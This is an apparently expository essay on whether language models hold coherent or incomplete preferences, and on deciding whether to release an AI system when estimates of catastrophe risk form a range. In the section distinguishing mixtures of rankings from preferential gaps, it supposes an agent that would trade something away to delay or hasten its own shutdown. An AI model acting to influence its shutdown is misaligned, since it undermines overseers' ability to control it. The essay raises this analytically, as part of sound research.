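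Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model saw two at a time and had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". They generally repeated each prompt ten times and swapped the order of the options.

They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next. In their version, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a spread *σ*(*x*), and the variations are independent and follow a bell curve. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

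P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, for example, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. The averages give a single complete ranking, and the spreads account for departures from it.

A single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle of preferences fell below 1% in the largest models. The utilities that larger models assigned to lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the lotteries' outcomes.

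### What a forced choice hides

Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how consistently a model picked the same outcome across repetitions and orders. But an agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences and does not choose consistently. An agent with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B", as in most experiments on people.

When a comparison was close, some models always gave the same letter, whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. They found that counting such answers as a 50–50 split made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. That would also happen if the model had a gap in its preferences, because the two outcomes would be given similar utilities in the fit.

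In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It consistently picked $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, but when the sum was $3,000 it always answered "A". The career chooser would similarly take the law job for a fortune and the clarinet if law paid almost nothing. To distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences, we would need to know what GPT-4o does at $3,100.

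Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. When the two portfolios were identical, most models chose almost entirely by position. This supports the view that models choose by position when two options tie, but they may also do so when their preferences have a gap. The study's "completeness index" cannot distinguish ties from gaps either, because it measures the probability that a model answers with one of the permitted letters. Someone torn between law and the clarinet would score 1 if they named either one. Most models scored close to 1.

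### Letting models decline

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. Besides choosing one of the two values, the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model.

The researchers also tested how well these stated preferences matched the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when every answer was forced. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to compare values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. Forcing answers about values therefore seems to add a lot of noise. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, many did so too often to leave a usable ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

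These rates do not measure preferential gaps, because "Equal Preference" describes a tie and "Depends" may be the correct answer to a question that omits relevant details. Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the secret and on who is asking, even for an agent that can rank every fully described outcome. Nielsen and Rigotti's human subjects reported gaps in only about 3% of comparisons, but they were comparing gambles with stated payoffs.

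### Filling in someone else's preferences

Models withhold judgement much less often about preferences they have been given. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of preferences, some of them incomplete, and asked questions such as whether someone preferred *a* to *b*. If the list didn't settle the question, the correct answer was that nobody could tell. The models were far less accurate on these questions than on matched questions that the list did settle, and in several settings their accuracy was close to zero.

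In one test, four models were given a person's ranking of single items and had to compare bundles of those items. When neither bundle was better item by item, all four almost always favoured the one containing the best single item, even if the other held 20 items. This is the trumping that Griffin described, but the models had not been told that the person's preferences worked this way, and their answers seldom included this assumption.

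Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give that answer when it had enough information. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b sometimes made the same mistake even without that option, calling two items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them.

These experiments test how models reason about preferences stated to them, not the models' own preferences. If a comparison is missing, it may have been left out of the description rather than being a gap in the person's preferences. In either case, a model acting for someone who relies on it can apply a rule that person never accepted, as it might if it chose law for the career chooser.

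Models also give inconsistent numbers when they estimate what a person would pay. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) described a person's tastes to six models and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $260 for one hotel room and $200 for another. If both rooms cost $180, it should also answer that the first could cost $60 more before the person became indifferent between the two. The two kinds of question gave persistently different results, even when the researchers averaged repeated answers.

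Ford and colleagues conclude that no single set of dollar values fits these judgements. Their test assumes that the price subtracts from the value of the room, so it rejects a common dollar scale but not necessarily a common ranking. Similarly, Buchanan and Foster found that models ranked portfolios fairly consistently, but adding a clearly inferior third portfolio could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. This matters because expected utility depends on the sizes of the differences in utility between options as well as their order.

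### A ranking that doesn't motivate

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides the best evidence for a single ranking. It fitted Thurstone-style utilities for seven models in four areas (religions, animals, countries and policies). The 28 fitted rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. The average error of 5.6% is still larger than the share of comparisons in which Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects reported a gap in their preferences, so even a fit this good could easily miss a few gaps.

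Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the preferred outcomes worked as incentives. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate texts, for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

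| Change to the prompt | How often the panel chose the entry written with it |
|---|---|
| High-ranked instead of low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other two show that the models could write better or worse entries and that an outcome mentioned in the prompt could affect their work. A utility function can therefore predict a model's answers to "A or B" questions without predicting how hard the model will work for the outcome it chose. In the opening section's terms, the utilities represent the model's choices but do not guide its effort.

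Choices about the model's own work may be more informative. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes experiments in which 20 models chose between tasks and then had to perform them. Models chose longer tasks when the work was creative than when it was tedious, such as alphabetising. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But the choices were forced, so they don't show whether the models' preferences were incomplete.

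### Noise around one ranking, or several rankings

A fit that predicts most choices may still miss a pattern in the errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such a pattern in seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which joke was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which US city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

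The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a chooser picks *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time. The condition requires them to pick *x* over *z* at least as often as the higher of those two rates. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this requirement. If a single scale determines the choices, *x* and *z* are at least as far apart on it as either of the other two pairs.

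For example, suppose someone always picks law with the pay rise over plain law, and picks plain law over the clarinet half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires them to always pick law with the pay rise over the clarinet, so they violate it if they still pick the clarinet half the time.

Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models' choices fell short of the condition, and compared this with the shortfall in simulated choices based on one ranking plus noise. They rejected the single noisy ranking in nearly all cases, and the violations remained when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

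The simulated choices depend only on the difference between two scores, so they do not cover the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues used. That version gives each outcome's utility its own spread and can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose $3,100 has an average utility of 1 and $3,000 an average of 0, both with tiny spreads, while a car has an average of 0 and a spread of 5. The chooser almost always picks $3,100 over $3,000, and picks $3,000 over the car half the time, but picks $3,100 over the car only 58% of the time. Unequal spreads could therefore explain some of the violations, but not the cycle with the athlete, because the chooser still picks the outcome with the higher average more than half the time.

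Chawla and colleagues propose instead that each of a model's answers comes from one of several rankings. They fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, each with its own noise. The mixtures usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains in the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

The table compares excess violations with the effective number of rankings. Excess violations are the average shortfall beyond what noise would produce, and the effective number gives less weight to rarely used rankings.

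| Model and task | Excess violations | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 0.078 | 4.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, city populations | 0.0002 | 1.11 |

In the three middle rows, the choices violate the condition but the mixture contains only one ranking, so something else must cause the violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could be mistaken for several rankings. Several rankings can also reflect confusion about a fact rather than several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in rankings that accounted for 41% of its answers, but 41st in its most common ranking.

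### Seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested mixtures more strictly. Five models judged which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. Each model made 21 comparisons at each of six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets in total. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

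| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with every choice at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking agrees with every choice at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives exactly the observed probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The first result is far better than chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of pairwise choice among seven options are transitive. It is also more compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* than it appears, because seven principles form 35 triples and a set fails the test if any triple forms a cycle. If each triple had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail.

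If a model always picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, every ranking in the mixture must put *x* above *z*, so the model must also always pick *x* over *z*. If it picks *x* over *z* only half the time, its choices meet the requirement for a single ranking but not the one for a mixture. Conversely, a model that picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* 60% of the time, but *x* over *z* only 40% of the time, fits a mixture but no single ranking.

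This result weakens the case for mixtures. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that random-utility models are equivalent to mixtures of strict rankings. The noisy mixtures of Chawla and colleagues therefore belong to the class that failed in 47 of the 60 sets. A mixture can still predict choices better than one ranking even if it doesn't describe them exactly, and a test for exact agreement will reject even a mixture that is very nearly right.

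Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging over severity and order hid this instability. After averaging, four of the five models had a transitive ranking that was also consistent with a mixture, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For three models, the researchers compared the average ranking with the rankings from the individual sets, and it matched none of them. Some studies, such as *Utility Engineering*, average over both orders before fitting utilities, which could create some of the coherence they report.

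Wasson and colleagues had to turn off the models' reasoning to read these probabilities. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models that reason before answering satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence more often, so the failure rates might be lower in ordinary use.

### Why a mixture is not a gap

In a mixture, the model applies one complete ranking at a time, chosen at random. A multi-utility representation applies all its utility functions at once and leaves two options unranked when the functions disagree about them. If a mixture applies the income ranking 70% of the time and the music ranking 30% of the time, the model picks law over the clarinet 70% of the time. A multi-utility representation implies no such rate, because its functions have no meaningful weights.

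An even mixture of the two rankings still passes the usual test for a gap, because it always picks law with the pay rise over plain law but picks either law job over the clarinet only half the time.

The difference matters for shutdown. Suppose an agent prefers a long run half the time and a short run the other half. It would look perfectly neutral on Cullen and colleagues' measure of how it chooses between lengths. But it would give something up to delay shutdown when it prefers a long run, and to hasten shutdown when it prefers a short one, whereas Thornley's neutral agent would do neither.

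### What a test of completeness would need

A better test would take two options between which the model doesn't choose consistently, such as the car and $3,000 for GPT-4o, and make small changes to one of them. Researchers should first check that the model picks $3,100 over $3,000 in both orders, to confirm that the change counts as an improvement. If the model then picks $3,100 over the car in both orders, the original options were probably tied. If it still chooses by position at both $2,900 and $3,100, a gap is more likely.

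The test should also include an improved version of the car, to rule out the explanation based on unequal spreads. In the example above, the car's utility had a spread of 5. If a fuel voucher raised the car's average utility by 1, then under Thurstone's model the chooser would pick the car with the voucher over the plain car only 56% of the time. If a language model almost always picks the car with the voucher, its utility for the car can't have independent noise with a spread that wide.

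A compromise option can help distinguish a gap from a mixture. An agent that switches between the income and music rankings would never choose an orchestra job that scores 6 on both, because either law or the clarinet scores 10 on each ranking. An agent with a gap might choose it. The test isn't conclusive, because a mixture could include a third ranking that favours compromises.

The model should therefore also be able to answer that two options are equal or that it can't rank them. Offering it identical options would test whether it uses these answers correctly, as most of Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects did. Those subjects had a financial reason to answer honestly, but Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that offering a language model an outcome it ranks highly would not have the same effect. Researchers could instead make the model carry out the task it chooses, as in *AI Revealed Preferences*,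 and pick the task at random whenever the model declines to rank the options.

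## Releasing an AI system when the risk of catastrophe is a range

Developers of language models also have to decide whether to release them, often without knowing how likely a release is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that releasing a system is worth 1 if all goes well and −100 if there is a catastrophe, that withholding it is worth 0, and that credible estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 0.1% to 5%.

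If that probability is *p*, release has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 1 − 101*p*. This is zero when *p* is 1/101, or about 0.99%, so the break-even point lies inside the range.

| Option | Expected value if *p* is 0.1% | Expected value if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.899 | −4.05 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Under maxmin, the developer withholds the system, because the lowest expected value is −4.05 for releasing it and 0 for withholding it. Maximality and E-admissibility permit either option, because each is better at one end of the range. A developer who follows maxmin can ignore the lower end and will withhold the system whenever the upper end is above 0.99%, even if almost every estimate is far below that.

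### Averaging two estimates

The developer could avoid choosing between these rules by combining the estimates into one probability, which statisticians call pooling, and then maximising expected value. If one adviser says 0.1% and another says 5%, the pooled probability depends on which kind of average the developer uses.

| Average | Pooled probability | Expected value of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
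| Arithmetic, (0.1% + 5%)/2 | 2.55% | −1.58 | Withhold |
| Geometric, √(0.1% × 5%) | 0.71% | 0.29 | Release |

The advisers and their evidence are the same in both rows, so the pooling rule alone decides whether the system comes out.

Each rule has advantages. Unlike the geometric average, the arithmetic average doesn't depend on how finely the advisers divide up the catastrophe. Suppose the first adviser splits their 0.1% into 0.09% for cyberattacks and 0.01% for pandemics, and the second splits their 5% into 0.5% and 4.5%. The geometric average is then 0.21% for each kind of catastrophe. These add up to 0.42%, compared with 0.71% before the split, although neither adviser has changed their mind. The geometric average also falls to zero if any adviser says zero.

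The geometric average handles new evidence better than the arithmetic average if we apply it to odds, where it gives a pooled probability of 0.72% in this case. If both advisers see a test result that is twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming than when one isn't, each doubles their odds, and the pooled odds double too. The arithmetic average gives 4.97% if we pool before the evidence and 4.86% if we pool after it, so the order matters.

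Equal weights are a further assumption. Both averages favour release if the higher estimate has less than about 18% of the weight, and withholding if it has more than about 59%. A credal set has no weights, so pooling its members adds information that the range doesn't contain.

### How far apart real estimates are

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasons. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new precautions, the experts' average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. Assuming practical precautions, the average was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

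In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts considered a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk.

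| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | Median 0.08% (slow) or 1% (rapid) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%, range 5% to 95% |

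Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. A loss of $100 billion is far more likely than the deaths of 800 million people, and the question put to attendees of a summit on existential risk didn't specify AI as the cause. The samples also differ, since most people who attend such a summit have already decided that the risk is serious. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among a Harvard audience for extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, whereas a very similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

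Forecasters still disagree when they all answer the same question. According to a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, estimates of AI extinction risk in a 2022 forecasting tournament ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero. The arithmetic average of those two percentiles is 18.5%, and the geometric average is 0.06%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in its panel's forecasts about AI to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

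Wording can matter more than expertise. *A major flaw* (2025) describes a survey in which the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found a much smaller effect among AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

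The developer needs to know how much this particular release would add to the risk, and none of these figures measures that. If other companies' systems already create a 5% chance of catastrophe, withholding has an expected value of −5, not 0. A release that raises the chance to 5.5% has an expected value of −4.56, so it is better by 0.44, even though the total risk is far above 0.99%. A survey answer about AI in general therefore can't settle whether to release this system.

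### How risk models assign probabilities

Risk modellers break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts with the catastrophe and works backwards to show which failures could cause it alone and which only in combination. Both methods became established in nuclear safety after a large American study of reactors in 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

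The example's range could come from one path through an event tree. The numbers below are invented, and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts an attack | 50% | 50% |
| The AI system gives decisive help | 10% | 50% |
| Defences fail | 10% | 40% |
| The damage becomes catastrophic | 20% | 50% |
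| **All four** | **0.1%** | **5%** |

No single step varies by more than a factor of five, but the product varies by a factor of fifty.

Modellers take such numbers from tests of AI systems, records of past incidents and the judgement of experts. Jackson and colleagues describe one method that starts with historical data on attacks. Experts then estimate how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would change each step of an attack. The modellers fit distributions to these estimates and run random simulations. Few people know enough about both AI and, say, biological weapons to give good estimates, so some teams ask language models instead. These teams are then relying on the same kind of system whose risk they are assessing.

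Jackson and colleagues report that both the structure of catastrophic risk scenarios and the values of their main parameters are contested. Analysts usually express this uncertainty through narrative or several alternative scenarios rather than explicit probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn against overconfidence in single estimates because, where data are sparse, a model's conclusions can change significantly across plausible inputs.

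Most models also treat the steps as independent, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Two steps that each have a 10% chance will both happen 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if the same ability determines both. In the release example, that difference is enough to move a borderline case well past the break-even point.

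A model also covers only the scenarios its makers listed, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds good enough for comparing precautions but think a threshold for release may need an upper bound.

They suggest running several models and averaging the results, as weather forecasters do, with more weight on models that have predicted well. This is arithmetic pooling, but for catastrophes that have never happened, there is no record of successful predictions to base the weights on. They also suggest comparing how the models rank precautions, which needs no pooling. Models that give very different estimates of the total risk may still rank precautions in the same order, and that agreement can guide the choice between them.

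### Rules that mixing can defeat

A regulator can't observe the probability of a catastrophe either, so it has to judge a system by evidence such as test results. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can deter every company that breaks a rule without deterring any that complies. In the paper's model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which caps the price it can charge depending on its test results. Entry should be profitable on average only for companies that comply.

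They prove that a suitable set of licences exists exactly when the distributions of evidence that break the rule form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that a random mixture of two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Such a set is a credal set, but it represents what the regulator wants to exclude rather than what anyone believes.

A checklist can easily fail the condition. For example, a rule might require a score above 60% on each of two tests. If one system scores 90% and 40%, and another scores 40% and 90%, both break the rule. A company that answers each question with one of the two systems, chosen at random, averages 65% on both tests and complies. But its expected revenue under any licence is the average of what the two systems would earn separately. If neither system would earn enough to cover the fee, the mixture wouldn't either, so a regulator who deters both systems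 also deters a company that complies. The regulator can extend the ban to all mixtures, but that would shut out some compliant companies.

A single limit avoids the problem because if dangerous answers must make up less than 1% of the total, no mixture of two systems at or above 1% will comply. The result assumes that companies respond rationally to expected profit, and it applies to behaviour that a regulator can sample. It can therefore help the regulator enforce a limit on dangerous answers, but it can't establish whether a release has a 0.1% or a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe.

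### Ignorance and bad tails

Maxmin is cautious only because the developer doesn't know *p*. If everyone agreed that *p* was 0.1%, it would release the system. Some people would still refuse, because they care more about the worst outcomes than an average does. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, propose a rule with a separate parameter for each attitude:

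- **Ignorance (*α*).** This sets how well a probability must fit the data to stay in the credal set. Lower values make the set wider.
- **Bad tails (*τ*).** This sets what share of the worst outcomes counts. The average loss over that share is the conditional value-at-risk.

The rule guards against the worst case in the credal set and counts only losses in the tail. When *τ* is 1, every outcome counts and the rule is maxmin. When *α* is 1, the credal set contains only the best-fitting estimate.

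In the release decision, lowering *τ* moves the break-even point from 1/101 to *τ*/101. When *τ* is 5%, the break-even point is about 0.05%, below the whole range. The developer therefore withholds the system even if *p* is known to be 0.1%. In that case, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of 0.1 percentage points of catastrophe and 4.9 of success, and their average value is (0.1 × −100 + 4.9 × 1)/5, or −1.02.

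The other parameter, *α*, matters when there is some data. After 100 independent trials without a catastrophe, the best-fitting estimate of *p* is zero, which favours release. With *α* at 0.05, the credal set keeps every probability that makes this record at least 5% as likely as the best estimate makes it. The set therefore runs up to 2.95%, and withholding is still the maxmin choice. Bringing the upper end below the break-even point would take 302 trials without a catastrophe, but nobody can run such trials when the catastrophe would be global.

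Löhr and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated car. A shortcut through hazards earned a higher average reward than a longer, safe route, but led to a crash in about 27% of drives. An agent that was averse to tail risk but relied on its best probability estimates took the shortcut as long as its data contained no crashes, because it estimated their probability as zero. The agent with a credal set never crashed, but it gave up the shortcut's higher average reward. Because the shortcut was in fact dangerous, the test doesn't measure how much reward the agent would lose by avoiding a safe one.

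A credal set protects an agent only if it is wide when the agent knows little. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) measures a network's missing knowledge by the width of its credal sets. But a range can be as overconfident as a single number. When Löhr and colleagues corrupted images of blood cells, the sets from several existing methods barely widened as accuracy fell, although the sets from their own method widened much more.

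### One number or a range

The first argument for using a single probability is that it keeps decisions consistent. A regulator who approves a system with a 2% risk and rejects an equally useful one with a 0.7% risk could get the same benefit more safely by swapping the decisions. This can't happen if the regulator gives each system a single probability and applies the same break-even point to both. If the regulator uses ranges instead, maximality may permit both decisions when each system is considered separately, much as it let Elga's agent refuse two bets that together guaranteed a profit.

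Accountability is another reason, because a company that profits from release can always cite the 0.1% estimate, and maximality will never rule its decision out. But a company asked for a single number can choose the geometric average. Fixing the method in advance prevents this, and a regulator could also fix a rule for ranges, such as a ban on release when the upper end exceeds 1%.

We can also score single probabilities against events, whereas a forecaster who always answers "0% to 100%" is never wrong. However, scoring works slowly for rare disasters. Sixty comparable releases without a catastrophe would be about twenty times as likely if *p* were 0.1% as if it were 5%. That would be good evidence for the lower figure, but if *p* were 5%, there would be a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe in sixty releases.

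Forecasters' scores on easier questions may not help much in deciding whose estimate of AI risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. A group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate forecasting), put it at 0.12%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from a separate project, compared subject experts with superforecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did equally well, so their near-term scores give no reason to believe one kind of forecaster over the other.

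The strongest argument for a range is that nobody knows enough to justify a single figure such as 0.71% or 2.55%. A range also shows which decisions are robust. If the upper end were 0.5%, release would be better under every estimate, and the developer would not need to settle which average to use. However, the ends of a range are exact numbers too, and they come from the same experts and the same sensitive questions. Under maxmin, the decision depends on whether the upper end is 0.9% or 1.1%.

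Critics say that decision rules using a range of probabilities either permit too much or lead to paralysis. Maximality is open to the first complaint because it allows both release and withholding. Bewley's rule, which keeps the status quo unless a change is better under every probability in the range, is open to the second. Under Bewley's rule, an unreleased system stays unreleased, but a system already released stays available, because withdrawing it isn't better under every probability either. This matters in practice because governments can act before or after release. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models after their release.

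Adding an option can help more than changing the decision rule. Suppose the developer could also release the system to vetted users only. This option is worth 0.6 if all goes well and cuts the probability of catastrophe to a tenth.

| Option | If *p* is 0.1% | If *p* is 0.71% | If *p* is 2.55% | If *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.90 | 0.29 | −1.58 | −4.05 |
| Limited release | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
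| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limited release is better than withholding under every estimate, so even maximality now rules out withholding. A developer who uses maxmin or either average chooses limited release. Full release remains permissible under maximality, because it is best if *p* is below about 0.44%. These results depend on the tenfold reduction holding across the whole range. If the model's weights might leak, or vetted users might pass on access, the size of the reduction is also uncertain, and the developer has to include that uncertainty in the comparison.
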